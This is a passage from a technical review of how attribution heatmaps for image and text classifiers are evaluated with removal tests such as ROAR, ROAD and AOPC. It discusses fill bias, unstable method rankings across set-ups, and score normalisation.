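I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Processing a heatmap without access to the model can lose information about the model but never add any.

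Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can lose all of this information and still get a better ROAR score. Their example uses two-bit inputs.

1. Both bits are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first bit.
2. Half of the heatmaps give the bits scores of (2, 1), and the other half give them (1, 2). One can think of these as correct heatmaps for two models, one using the first bit and the other using the second.
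3. ROAR sets the higher-scored bit to 0 and retrains. For the first model this destroys the label information, so accuracy is 50%. For the second model the first bit survives, so accuracy is 100%. The average is 75%.
4. A processing step adds up the two scores, gives the total to the first bit and gives slightly less to the second. Both heatmaps add up to 3, so both become, for example, (3, 2.9).
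5. ROAR now removes the first bit for both models, and the average accuracy falls to 50%.

The processed heatmap gets the better score even though it is the same for both models and so cannot show which bit either one uses.

This works because the processing step happens to favour the bit that carries the label. Favouring the second bit would have raised the accuracy to 100% and made the score worse. The proof therefore shows that an uninformative heatmap can score better than a correct one, but it doesn't show that smoothing usually helps. It also relies on retraining, because if the second model were tested without it, removing the first bit would change nothing and the correct heatmap would score better.

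#### Scattered pixels and single blocks

Comparing two random masks shows how much a mask's shape alone can affect accuracy. Song and colleagues removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle at random positions from the CUB-200 images, then retrained the network. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
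| One rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Neither mask depends on the model or on what the image shows, so the whole gap comes from the masks' shape. Scattered holes leave parts of every eye and feather visible, and a retrained network can learn to use these parts. A rectangle can hide the whole bird. Photographers tend to put the bird in the centre, and a rectangle that covers half of the image always includes the centre, because each of its sides must be at least half as long as the matching side of the image.

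Real heatmaps follow a similar pattern. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each mask, which is low when neighbouring positions are mostly alike, as in a compact mask. Across the unsmoothed heatmaps, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is a correlation, and methods with compact masks may also be better at locating evidence.

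Smoothing can also improve the order of the pixels. Suppose three neighbouring pixels each contribute 2 to the output and three others each contribute 1. A noisy heatmap gives the first group scores of 4, 0 and 2 and the second group 0, 3 and 0, so removing pixels in order of score mixes the two groups. Averaging the scores within each group gives 2 and 1, the correct contributions. The averaged heatmap contains no more information than the noisy one, but its better score is justified because it orders the pixels better. The results for smoothed heatmaps are therefore strong evidence that a ROAR score does not measure information about the model, but weaker evidence that every gain from smoothing is unjustified.

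Compact masks have an advantage in only some removal tests. Wang and Wang found with Grad-CAM that scattered holes can disturb the network more than compact ones when it isn't retrained. ROAD normally skips retraining too, but its fill repairs isolated holes well and large ones badly, which probably explains why smoothing still helped in ROAD.

### Methods built from the same operation as the test

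Occlusion and Shapley values produce heatmaps by removing parts of the image and recording the output, which is also what the test does. Blücher and colleagues make the overlap explicit. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the regions in the set S remain. The Shapley value of region i is

φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets that do not contain i, and the weights w(S) depend only on the size of the set. A perturbation curve is a series of values of v for smaller and smaller sets. Blücher and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability for Shapley values and the probability itself for the curve, but both require the same altered images.

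The fill is part of v, so a heatmap method and a test that use the same fill also share its errors. Suppose a black square on a patch of grass happens to look like part of a crossword and lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.3. Occlusion with a black fill then gives the grass a relevance of 0.3. A test with a black fill removes the grass early and measures the same drop, which appears to confirm the heatmap. If the test filled the patch with new grass instead, the drop would probably disappear.

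Occlusion is even guaranteed the best possible score on some tests. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove this for two measures on text. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the prediction. The other removes each word by itself and computes the rank correlation between the resulting drops in the output and the heatmap's scores. Occlusion scores are those drops, so the correlation is always 1. The single deletion score of Hesse and colleagues works the same way, so an occlusion heatmap made with the same network, patches and fill would get a perfect score.

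The proof for the first measure is correct only for two classes. Suppose three classes start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one word changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and removing another changes them to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22. Occlusion ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers the top class's probability more, but only removing the second word changes the prediction.

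This guarantee does not extend to a whole perturbation curve. Zhou and Shah computed comprehensiveness minus sufficiency over all removal steps, which is the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. On film reviews, occlusion scored 0.469, Shapley values 0.578 and LIME 0.649. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it can miss redundant words, such as "great" and "superb" in the same review. Shapley values and LIME also remove words in combination, as happens in the later steps of the curve.

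### Searching for the best curve

A researcher can also search directly for the order that produces the best curve. Hase and colleagues did this in 2021 for sets of words, and Zhou and Shah did it for complete rankings. Zhou and Shah's search tries every word in a sentence as the most important one and keeps the 100 best choices. It then tries every remaining word in second place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, and continues until it has ranked all the words. The final rankings scored 0.720 on the film reviews, clearly better than LIME. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

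A photograph has too many pixels for this search, so two papers from 2026 train a network to predict a good order.

#### Optimising insertion and deletion

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, present Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce a heatmap from the classifier's internal features. In each training step, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the highest-scored pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the original class. Picking the top pixels is an all-or-nothing choice that gives no useful gradient, so the method computes the gradient from a smooth approximation.

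The table gives insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a blurred fill for insertion and zeros for deletion.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |

The result on VGG-16 shows that training on the curve does not guarantee the best score. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts the heatmap in one pass, while RISE tests many masked copies of each image.

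They also checked whether Ra-NEM depends on the fills used in training. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 in the test with blur and zeros, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three fills. This gap is negligible, since repeated training runs on ResNet-50 differed by up to 0.021. This is good evidence that Ra-NEM did not merely adapt to the test's fills, although it covers only one classifier. The version trained with all three fills beat RISE on ConvNeXt by a margin that varied with the test fill, from 0.199 with zeros to 0.163 with noise and 0.063 with blur.

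#### Learning the ranking

*Learn to Rank* introduces AHA, which optimises deletion and insertion scores through a soft version of sorting. AHA spreads each region over several ranks, so a region might be 80% in first place and 20% in second. The training images blend the photograph and the fill in matching proportions. Small changes in the heatmap then change the score smoothly, which makes training possible.

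The main test evaluates explanations of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averages the scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. AHA scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion, and three further optimisation steps on each test image raised its score to 0.527. TIS, which removes sets of tokens without optimising the curve, scored 0.496. MDA, which searches for the best patch order for each image, scored 0.456.

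The paper also compares the methods on 5,000 images in MDA's own set-up, which uses black for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion. It then repeats the comparison with ROAD, which uses a noisy linear fill that the other tests don't use.

| Method | MDA's set-up | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

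MDA beat TIS in its own set-up but fell behind it under ROAD. Its lead had come entirely from insertion with the adapted blur, where it scored 0.856 against TIS's 0.761. On deletion it was already worse, at 0.232 against 0.196. One would expect a method adapted to one fill to lose its lead under another, but the fill may not be the only difference, since ROAD normally records accuracy instead of probability. AHA narrowly stayed in first place under ROAD.

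Another experiment in the paper raises a different doubt, because an AHA explainer trained for a related network, ViT-B/32, scored 0.650 when its heatmaps were tested on ViT-B/16. MDA and TIS scored lower in the same set-up, even though their heatmaps were computed for ViT-B/16 itself. The explainer had received no signal from ViT-B/16, but it contains DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, so it can recognise objects without the classifier's help.

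*Learn to Rank* presents this as successful transfer, arguing that networks that classify correctly tend to rely on similar evidence. That is plausible for two such similar networks. But if another network's heatmap scores nearly as well, a high score cannot show that a heatmap describes one particular network. In a separate demonstration, the team trained a classifier to recognise sunglasses by a small white circle. An explainer trained for the original classifier first highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses, and switched to the circle only after several optimisation steps on the altered classifier.

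### When optimising the curve is legitimate

Møller and colleagues argue that if these curves measure a desirable property, optimising them is a principled way to make heatmaps. Zhou and Shah ask why researchers who trust a measure to judge explanations would not also use it to find them. This is a good argument when the curve measures exactly what the user wants, such as which few regions are enough to preserve the prediction.

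It is less convincing for a user who wants to know what the model used in the original image. The curve also depends on how the model handles damaged images, and a search can exploit that. Zhou and Shah give the example of a word that matters in one sentence with many of its words removed, but hardly anywhere else. Their search might rank that word too high. In photographs, a search might similarly pick out adversarial pixels, as integrated gradients may do. AHA ranks whole regions during training partly to avoid this.

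To test for such overfitting, Zhou and Shah added random noise to their rankings. The scores from the search fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures, but the search still scored best on the measure it optimised. On a measure it had not optimised, it changed the prediction after removing 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. This second check is limited because both measures delete words in the same way.

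For a more independent check, the researchers randomised the labels of the reviews and inserted sentences that gave away the new labels, so a model had to rely on the inserted text. When only one class received such sentences, the search placed 92% of the inserted words at the top of its ranking, against 84% for LIME. When both classes received them, the search found 67%, LIME 72% and plain gradients 70%, although plain gradients had scored only 0.218 on the curve. The search still produced useful explanations, but the method with the best curve did not always give the best explanation.

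Similarly, removing a whole bird destroys more evidence than removing the same number of scattered pixels. A heatmap that is compact because it highlights the bird deserves its better score, unless any compact mask would have scored as well.

### Controls

The following controls help separate deserved scores from undeserved ones.

| Control | What to test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed copies | Every heatmap before and after the same filters | A method loses its lead once the others are smooth too |
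| Edge detector | A map of the edges in each image | It scores as well as the heatmap |
| Block-shaped random masks | Random rectangles of the same total area | They lower the output or accuracy as much as the heatmap |
| Held-out fill | A fill that the method did not use or train on | The method drops in the ranking |
| Another network's heatmap | A heatmap made for a different classifier | It scores nearly as well |

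Suppose removing half of each CUB-200 image according to a compact heatmap lowers accuracy to 0.30. Removing scattered random pixels instead gives 0.71, but removing a random rectangle gives 0.28, so the heatmap's good score may be due only to the compact shape of the removed region. For a heatmap with several separate areas, random rectangles of similar number and size would be a fairer comparison.

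Smoothed copies need more careful interpretation, because a filter can remove noise as well as change the heatmap's shape. Smoothing a random heatmap helps separate the two effects, since it contains no signal to recover. If its score also improves, the change in shape must be responsible. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting each method's total variation next to its score.

An edge detector's output does not depend on the model, yet it beat three attribution methods in the original ROAR experiments. A heatmap from another network is a stricter control because it also marks objects, but a high score for it is harder to interpret, since the two networks may use the same evidence.

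A held-out fill is useful only if it can separate good heatmaps from random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested six class-specific methods on breast MRI scans. With a black fill far outside the normal intensity range, the methods' deletion scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.358 and random order scored 0.355, so a change of rank under such a fill would mean little. When the researchers instead blocked the transformer's attention to the removed patches, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

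Another control in the same study averages a method's heatmaps over all classes. This keeps areas that the method marks for every class but removes much of what is specific to one prediction. With averaging, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline's 0.512, so most of its lead over that baseline did not come from marking the same conspicuous areas for every class. The averaged version also used absolute gradients where the original kept only positive evidence, which may explain part of the loss.

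## Whether the ranking of methods survives a change of set-up

A paper that introduces an attribution method usually compares it with older ones in a removal test that uses one fill, one region size and one or two networks. Readers who work with other images and networks need to know whether the ranking still holds. Several studies have tested the same methods in many set-ups, and the rankings often changed.

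### Rankings that differ from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. A test must be reliable to be valid, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. The team checked reliability because they didn't have the correct heatmaps they would have needed to check validity.

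They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. They compared gradient sensitivity, gradient times input, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores. They also included a Sobel edge detector for comparison. They replaced up to 100 single pixels in each image, about a tenth of the total, with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

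Each image gives its own ranking of the methods. To measure how well these rankings agree, the team used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If all images give the same ranking, α is 1. If the rankings are random, α is near 0, and if they disagree systematically, α is negative.

For example, suppose methods A, B and C rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, so their average, D_o, is 0.67. D_e, the average squared difference between any two of the six ranks, is 1.6, so α is 1 − 0.67 / 1.6 = 0.58. With thousands of images and no ties, α is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

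The table gives α after 100 pixels are removed. The last row instead gives the correlation between the pixels' scores and the drops in output when they are removed one at a time.

| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

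Researchers often treat α values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the best value here is only 0.48. Including the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, raised the best value from 0.37 to 0.48. In MoRF order with the mean colour, α rose from 0.29 after 20 pixels to 0.48 after 100, so a longer run might have given more consistent rankings.

The average ranking of methods can still be meaningful when α is low. If method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images, A is almost certainly better on average, but its heatmap for the next image is only slightly more likely than not to be the better one. Tomsett and colleagues similarly found very narrow confidence intervals around the average scores but large differences between images. Low reliability therefore matters most to people who depend on a single heatmap.

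The average ranking also changed with the set-up. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, and SHAP came first when they were filled with random colours. In LeRF order, the ranking was the same with both fills and roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

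Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that edge-like heatmaps give low scores to large areas of one colour. Filling these areas with the mean colour removes little information, which helps such heatmaps in LeRF order. The second is that gradient times input and SHAP have negative scores, so LeRF removal starts with the pixels that count against the class. Both methods did worse than random order in this test. The network was more than 99% confident about 59% of all the images, and on those images removing evidence against the class could barely raise the probability. On the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, both methods did better than random.

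#### Do the measures agree with one another?

For each method, the team also correlated the scores that different measures gave to the same images. The fill is the mean colour unless the table lists another.

| Measures compared | Gradient sensitivity | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF with mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
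| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the measures do not all capture the same property. The agreement between MoRF and LeRF may be even worse than it looks, because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order but bad in LeRF order. If the table correlates the raw scores, as it appears to, SHAP's correlation of 0.77 means that images with good MoRF scores tended to have bad LeRF scores.

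A likely explanation is that the model's output drops easily for some images, whichever pixels the test removes. Frog images fit this pattern, because their heatmaps scored better than those of other classes in MoRF order and worse in LeRF order. The MoRF scores of different attribution methods were also correlated across images, at 0.47 to 0.67 on average. Much of a heatmap's score therefore seems to depend on the image rather than the heatmap.

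The experiment covers one network and one dataset of tiny images. The team presents it as an example of how these measures can be unreliable, and recommends running the same checks on other models. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) also drew on psychological testing to propose a reliability check for heatmap measures on ImageNet.

### Forty set-ups

Blücher and colleagues varied the set-up much more widely. They combined five fills, four region counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups and ran them all on the same 100 ImageNet photographs. They ranked LRP, gradient times input, gradient sensitivity, integrated gradients, noise-averaged versions of the last two, and random order.

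The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. The paper warns that a researcher could promote any method by choosing the set-up in which it does best.

| Fill and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, MoRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient sensitivity |
| Training image, LeRF | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Integrated gradients |
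| Diffusion, MoRF | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, LeRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient sensitivity |

#### A reliability score for the set-up

Blücher and colleagues gave each set-up a reliability score, R, to find out which ones to trust. R is the area under the perturbation curve when regions are removed in random order, which is the average probability of the original class during the removal. A high R means that the network can still recognise the class from what is left. R uses the probability of the original class rather than the highest probability because a network can be confident for the wrong reason. For example, a patch from a training image can raise the highest probability while lowering that of the original class.

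R depends more on how removed pixels are filled in than on the number of regions, their shape or the model. When R was low, a random ranking consistently beat established attribution methods in both removal orders, which is a clear sign that the test was not working.

R also helped predict which set-ups would agree. The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the most frequent one, giving the top places the most weight. In MoRF order, this agreement correlated more strongly with R (0.79) than with the number of regions (0.57). In LeRF order, it correlated slightly more strongly with the number of regions (0.53) than with R (0.45), and medium values of R seemed to give the most consistent rankings.

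R does not measure whether the fill removes the evidence. A fill that put back the original pixels would get the highest possible R but make the test useless.

#### Why the random baseline cancels

The difference between MoRF and LeRF comes partly from how much room each order leaves for improvement. Let M be the area under a heatmap's MoRF curve and L the area under its LeRF curve. A low M and a high L are good. (The January 2024 preprint labels these directions the wrong way round in its equation 3, but its first figure and later equations have them right.) The heatmap's gains over random order are

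MoRF gain = R − M

LeRF gain = L − R.

The output is a probability, so M cannot fall below 0 and L cannot rise above 1. The MoRF gain is therefore at most R, and the LeRF gain is at most 1 − R. If a harsh fill gives an R of 0.2, for example, even a perfect heatmap can gain at most 0.2 in MoRF order. The LeRF gain has the same limit when a gentle fill gives an R of 0.8.

The experiments support this argument. The gaps between the attribution methods' MoRF curves grew with R (correlation 0.88), while the gaps between their LeRF curves shrank (correlation −0.92). MoRF therefore separates the methods well when R is high and poorly when R is low, and LeRF does the opposite.

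Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two gains to get the symmetric relevance gain:

(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M.

R cancels because both gains are distances from the same random curve, one measured below it and the other above it. The invented numbers below show one heatmap tested with two fills.

| Fill | R | M | L | MoRF gain | LeRF gain | Symmetric gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
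| Harsh | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With the symmetric gain, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 different rankings, which disagreed only on the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied less across the set-ups. Its standard deviation was about 0.02, compared with about 0.10 for its MoRF gain and 0.11 for its LeRF gain.

This is good evidence that the combined score depends less on the set-up than the score from either order alone. But M and L still come from damaged images, which the cancellation does not repair. Suppose a heatmap's highest-scored pixels are scattered and its lowest-scored pixels form one compact background. If scattered holes disturb the network more than a compact one, M falls but L hardly changes, so the symmetric gain rises even though the heatmap is no more faithful.

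Picard and colleagues tried the symmetric gain with more attribution methods and a wider range of fills, and found that the rankings were still not entirely consistent.

Papers also report the symmetric gain on different scales. *LibraGrad* (2024) averages L and 100 − M, both in per cent, so a random heatmap scores about 50 instead of 0. If area L exceeds area M by 40 points, that difference becomes a score of 70.

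#### The final ranking

For their main comparison, Blücher and colleagues used the standard ResNet-50, 25 regions and Telea inpainting. Besides Shapley values, they tested two simpler methods based on removal. PredDiff removes one region from the full image, and ArchAttribute adds one region to an image that is otherwise completely filled in.

| Attribution method | Symmetric gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, Telea inpainting | 0.47 |
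| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, Telea inpainting | 0.33 |
| Gradient sensitivity, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.25 |
| ArchAttribute, Telea inpainting | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

Some of these scores depend heavily on how the researchers processed the heatmaps. Taking absolute values raised the score of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, but that of integrated gradients only from 0.23 to 0.24. The researchers tested integrated gradients only with a baseline of zero, so its low score may not apply to other baselines.

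The paper concludes that methods based on removing regions are significantly more faithful than methods that score pixels. The set-up favours them somewhat, because it removes 25 large regions and averages the pixel scores within each. In another comparison, which used a diffusion fill and measured only the MoRF gain, the best Shapley values scored 0.22 and LRP scored 0.21, so most of the lead disappeared. LRP also takes much less computation.

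Part of the Shapley values' lead also comes from computing them with the same fill as the test. The table shows how much symmetric gain they lost when the two fills differed.

| Fill in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training image | Test: colour from the image | Test: Telea inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training image | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
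| Colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Telea inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The matching fill did better in three of the four tests and was 0.002 worse in the other. The effect of a mismatch ranged from almost nothing to a loss of 0.072, which is more than half of the 0.12 by which the matched Shapley values beat LRP. Shapley values still beat LRP in the main comparison even with the worst mismatch, so matching alone does not explain why they rank first, at least with this network and this number of regions.

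#### Settings of the attribution method

The ranking can also depend on how much computation each attribution method gets. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) split five methods that work by covering parts of an image into their components and tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measured the symmetric gain, in per cent, filling removed pixels only with the image's mean colour.

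When each method used 50 copies of an image with random parts covered, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 and RISE scored 16.0. With thousands of copies, LIME scored 25.8, RISE 25.6 and SHAP 24.0. LIME fits one weight for each of about 49 regions, plus a constant, so 50 copies barely determine the fit. A paper comparing LIME and RISE could therefore report a clear winner with 50 copies but would find almost no difference with thousands.

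### Choosing settings so that a favoured method wins

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that a researcher could exploit this freedom without doing anything that looks unusual. They tested LRP, gradient sensitivity and Kernel SHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, on four image datasets. They used 18 combinations of settings common in the literature: three step sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise, and blur), and heatmaps with or without normalisation. Their score was the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better.

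On MNIST, changing only how removed pixels were filled in changed which method ranked first. With uniform noise, gradient sensitivity came first with 20.23 (lower is better), followed by Kernel SHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, followed by gradient sensitivity with 22.96 and Kernel SHAP with 24.87.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for settings that would improve a chosen method's score relative to the others. On PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first.

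| Method favoured by the settings | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search did not always succeed. On ImageNet, gradient sensitivity stayed in first place whichever method the settings were chosen to favour, but its lead was sometimes very small. With the settings chosen for Kernel SHAP, the scores were 74.21 for gradient sensitivity, 74.66 for Kernel SHAP and 74.93 for LRP. Judged by these scores alone, the three methods would seem equally good.

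Changing the settings also improved each method's score separately, for example lowering LRP's area on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of such a change can come from how the area is calculated. Some of the MNIST areas are above 50, so they appear to be sums of the outputs over all steps, not averages. Removing 56 pixels per step instead of 28 would then halve the area even if the curve kept its shape. This does not affect comparisons between methods under the same settings, but it makes the absolute scores easy to manipulate.

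#### Averaging the ranks

The proposed remedy is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Across all four datasets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and gradient sensitivity 0.41, where 0 is best. Gradient sensitivity came last even though it had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the standard settings. The ranks varied by 0.14 to 0.31, so the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is too small to show which is better.

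Averaging over settings makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. Two of the three fills in this study are noise, so a method that scores well with noise fills has an advantage. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of options could make manipulation easier, and that the amount of computation grows quickly as methods and settings are added.

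The ranking also depends on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B under two settings and B beats A under a third, so A has the better average rank. Now add two methods that come last under the first two settings but finish between B and A under the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, so B now has the better average rank although neither method's heatmaps have changed.

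An easier safeguard is to choose the settings before seeing the results. *MambaLIFT* selected the attribution methods' settings on separate calibration images and named mean-colour replacement as the main test in advance. This prevents researchers from picking the most favourable fill afterwards, but the fill they choose in advance may still be a poor one, so the paper's second run with blur is useful.

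### When a stable ranking is still wrong

Pooling results from many networks and datasets can still produce a questionable ranking. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods with six convolutional networks on photographs of food, scenes, objects and land seen from above. They used 13 network-dataset pairs, each in both MoRF and LeRF order, for a total of 26 test cases.

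Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets met this threshold. Removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) did not give strongly correlated rankings in any of nine comparisons. None of the four cases tried with the ROAD test from Rong and colleagues met the threshold either. Rankings were much steadier during the training of a single network. A ResNet-18 gave nearly the same ranking after 100, 150 and 200 passes through its training data.

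Duan and colleagues pooled the 26 rankings by counting how often each method beat each of the others. If one method beats another in a share P of the cases, the difference between their final scores should be close to log(P / (1 − P)). Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. If the logarithm is natural, this difference means that gradient times input beats integrated gradients in only about 56% of the cases. LRP came fifth with −0.22, and deconvolution came last with −3.97.

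This ranking contradicts the one from Blücher and colleagues, in which gradient times input came last and LRP beat every other method that scores pixels. Both teams combined the two removal orders and checked many set-ups, so at least one of the rankings does not hold in general. The tests differ in several ways that could affect the ranking. One measured accuracy, while the other measured the probability of the original class and averaged pixel scores over regions, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Neither study can show which ranking is closer to the truth.

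Averaging over set-ups also cannot remove an error they all share. Duan and colleagues expect a larger variety of test cases to make missingness bias more neutral, which should work if the bias favours different methods in different cases. But if the fill improves the scores of compact heatmaps in all 26 cases, it will also improve their position in the pooled ranking.

The edge detector in the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a result can be consistent but wrong. It was among the best methods in LeRF order with both fills, although it never used the network. In MoRF order it usually ranked low, and including it made the rankings look more reliable.

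A shared error may also explain why insertion looks so stable. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by insertion score depended much less on the fill than rankings by deletion score. But insertion starts from an image that contains only the fill, and 80% of its score came from steps where the images were far from the training data. For deletion, 80% of the score came from fewer steps, on images much closer to that data. They suggest that insertion favors whichever method brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, regardless of the fill. Choosing insertion for its steadier rankings would therefore mean relying on images further from the training data.

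## Reading a score and comparing it across models

An AOPC has no fixed scale. In the earlier four-region example, the output fell from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which gave an AOPC of 0.50. Suppose a less confident model's output falls from 0.50 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the same removals. Each drop is half as large, so the curve has the same shape, but the AOPC is only 0.25. The area under the curve is also smaller, at 0.25 instead of 0.40. The confident model's heatmap therefore scores better on AOPC, where higher is better, but worse on the area under the curve, where lower is better.

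Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured this effect in a pedestrian detector on two sets of street scenes, PIE and JAAD. The heatmaps came from D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. The area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the detector's starting score on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. On PIE, the area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. A curve that starts low has little area beneath it whatever the heatmap looks like, so the smaller area for the least confident detections does not by itself show that their heatmaps were more faithful.

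### The best and worst possible scores

Two models with the same starting score can still have different limits. Edin and colleagues show this with four toy models that take four features, all equal to 1. Each model outputs 1 for the full input and 0 with all features removed. Their AOPC leaves out the unaltered input and divides by the number of features, so with four features it is a quarter higher than under the formula used earlier.

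One linear model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Removing its features from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The opposite order gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. For another linear model, with the weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the averages are 0.90 and 0.35. In both models, weight times value is exactly the right attribution. The second model gets better scores in both orders only because its weight is concentrated in fewer features.

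The other two models combine features in pairs. The OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of features 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of features 3 and 4 is. The AND model instead requires both features of a pair to be present. The table shows the lowest, highest and average AOPC over all 24 removal orders.

| Model | Lowest | Average order | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread weights | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
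| Linear, concentrated weights | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst removal order in the AND model scores higher than the best order in the OR model. Redundant features keep the OR model's output up after the first removal, while in the AND model, removing either feature of a pair eliminates the whole pair's contribution.

The highest possible AOPC differs just as much between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but a poor result for the BERT model.

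### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

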